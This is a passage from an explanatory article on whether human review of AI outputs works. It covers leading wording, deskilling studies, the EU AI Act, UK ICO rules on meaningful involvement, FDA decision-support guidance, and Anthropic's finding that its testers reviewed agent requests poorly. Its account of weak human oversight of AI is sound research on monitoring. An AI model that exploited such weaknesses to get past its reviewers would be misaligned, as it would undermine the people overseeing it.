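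An organisation can find leading language by reading the screens, but not how much that language affects decisions. To measure the effect, it can show the suspect wording to a random half of reviewers and a plainer version to the rest. If reviewers approve 97% of cases with the original wording and 93% with the plainer wording, and the evidence on the screen is the same, the original wording was producing about four extra approvals in every 100 cases.

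### Skills that fade

Reviewers may also become worse at the work after using AI for a long time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out adenomas. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

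The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers couldn't randomise the period, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. Each doctor had also done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real loss of skill within three months would be surprisingly fast. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off because they had got used to its help with the search.

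Newcomers may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The experiment was randomised, so the AI probably caused the difference, but it covered only one short session and an immediate quiz. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most.

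Skill loss can make an AI-assisted review process look better than it is. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time alone and 82% with the AI's help. A year later, they are right 72% of the time alone and 82% with help. The benefit of the AI seems to have grown from two points to ten, but the assisted results haven't improved. An organisation should therefore keep the baseline it measured before introducing the AI, and compare later unassisted results with that baseline as well as with assisted results. The unassisted cases also give reviewers regular practice, though it isn't known how many they need to keep their skills.

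### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rule on automation bias, but it doesn't apply yet. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of over-reliance, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. That regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The industry association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to an article in the National Law Review.

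Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This resembles a second review, but the Act doesn't expressly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer.

European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. In October 2026, EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported that the Dutch regulator had penalised the company for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events from 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed. Because the regulator found that the decisions were fully automated, the case doesn't settle how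 much human involvement would have made them lawful.

Britain has tried to answer that question. Under reforms in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is "solely automated" if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. If such a decision also has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them contest it and offer human intervention. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained what it considers meaningful in a draft of 31 March. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

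- review the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome, with the authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

The draft applies these criteria to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. An organisation that relies on human involvement can use the unassisted samples and second reviews described above to test its review process, but not to replace it. In the division of labour that worked best in the fact-checking experiments, the AI decided the high-confidence cases. Under the draft, such decisions are solely automated, so they need the extra safeguards if they significantly affect people, even if the AI is more accurate than any reviewer.

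The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person was involved. Its criteria don't include the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, but this would be much better evidence of active involvement than a log showing that someone clicked "approve".

The draft was still not final by mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The law firm also summarises the ICO's research on recruitment, which found that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions, several of them without knowing or acknowledging it. An organisation may therefore have human review on paper that the regulator wouldn't count.

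In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers clinicians' independence when deciding whether software that advises them is a medical device. A 2016 law exempts such software if it meets four conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes one of them, which is that the software must be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. If software doesn't meet this condition, the FDA can regulate it as a device.

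The FDA interpreted these conditions in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in January 2026. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* notes that the FDA dropped automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of whether software merely supports a clinician. However, a National Law Review article points out that the agency now considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision under the condition on independent review. Software for urgent decisions generally fails that condition because clinicians don't have time to check the basis for its recommendations, according to the CITI Program, a training provider. This fits the evidence from pathology, where experts relied more on the AI when they had ten seconds per image. But the condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a developer can meet it by displaying the evidence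 clearly, whether or not any clinician reads it.

### Do the rules assume abilities that people lack?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do what they require, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it in the right cases. Green considers such policies worse than useless because they make it easier to justify a flawed algorithm and to blame front-line staff for its mistakes.

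Much of the evidence so far suggests that meeting formal requirements for oversight does not ensure that reviewers are independent. Under Article 14, reviewers should be aware of automation bias, but on-screen warnings did not protect the raters in the DeepMind experiments. The ICO's draft says reviewers should be trained, but planted errors still lowered the scores of the trained doctors in Pakistan. Reviewers can also have the authority to overrule a system but almost never use it well.

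The usual reply is that oversight an organisation has tested differs from nominal oversight, where someone's name is on the approval. People can resist wrong suggestions under some conditions, as the most experienced readers of brain scans and most of the lung pathologists did. Under Green's own proposal, which is compatible with this reply, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works before using it. The public would also have a chance to reject the plan.

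An organisation that tests its reviewers has to be willing to act on a bad result. Anthropic's testers did so poorly that the company made an automated check the default. That is a reasonable response to the evidence, although Anthropic also benefits when its agent can work without interruption. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may well do better when they see a few important requests instead of hundreds of routine ones, but the study didn't test that.
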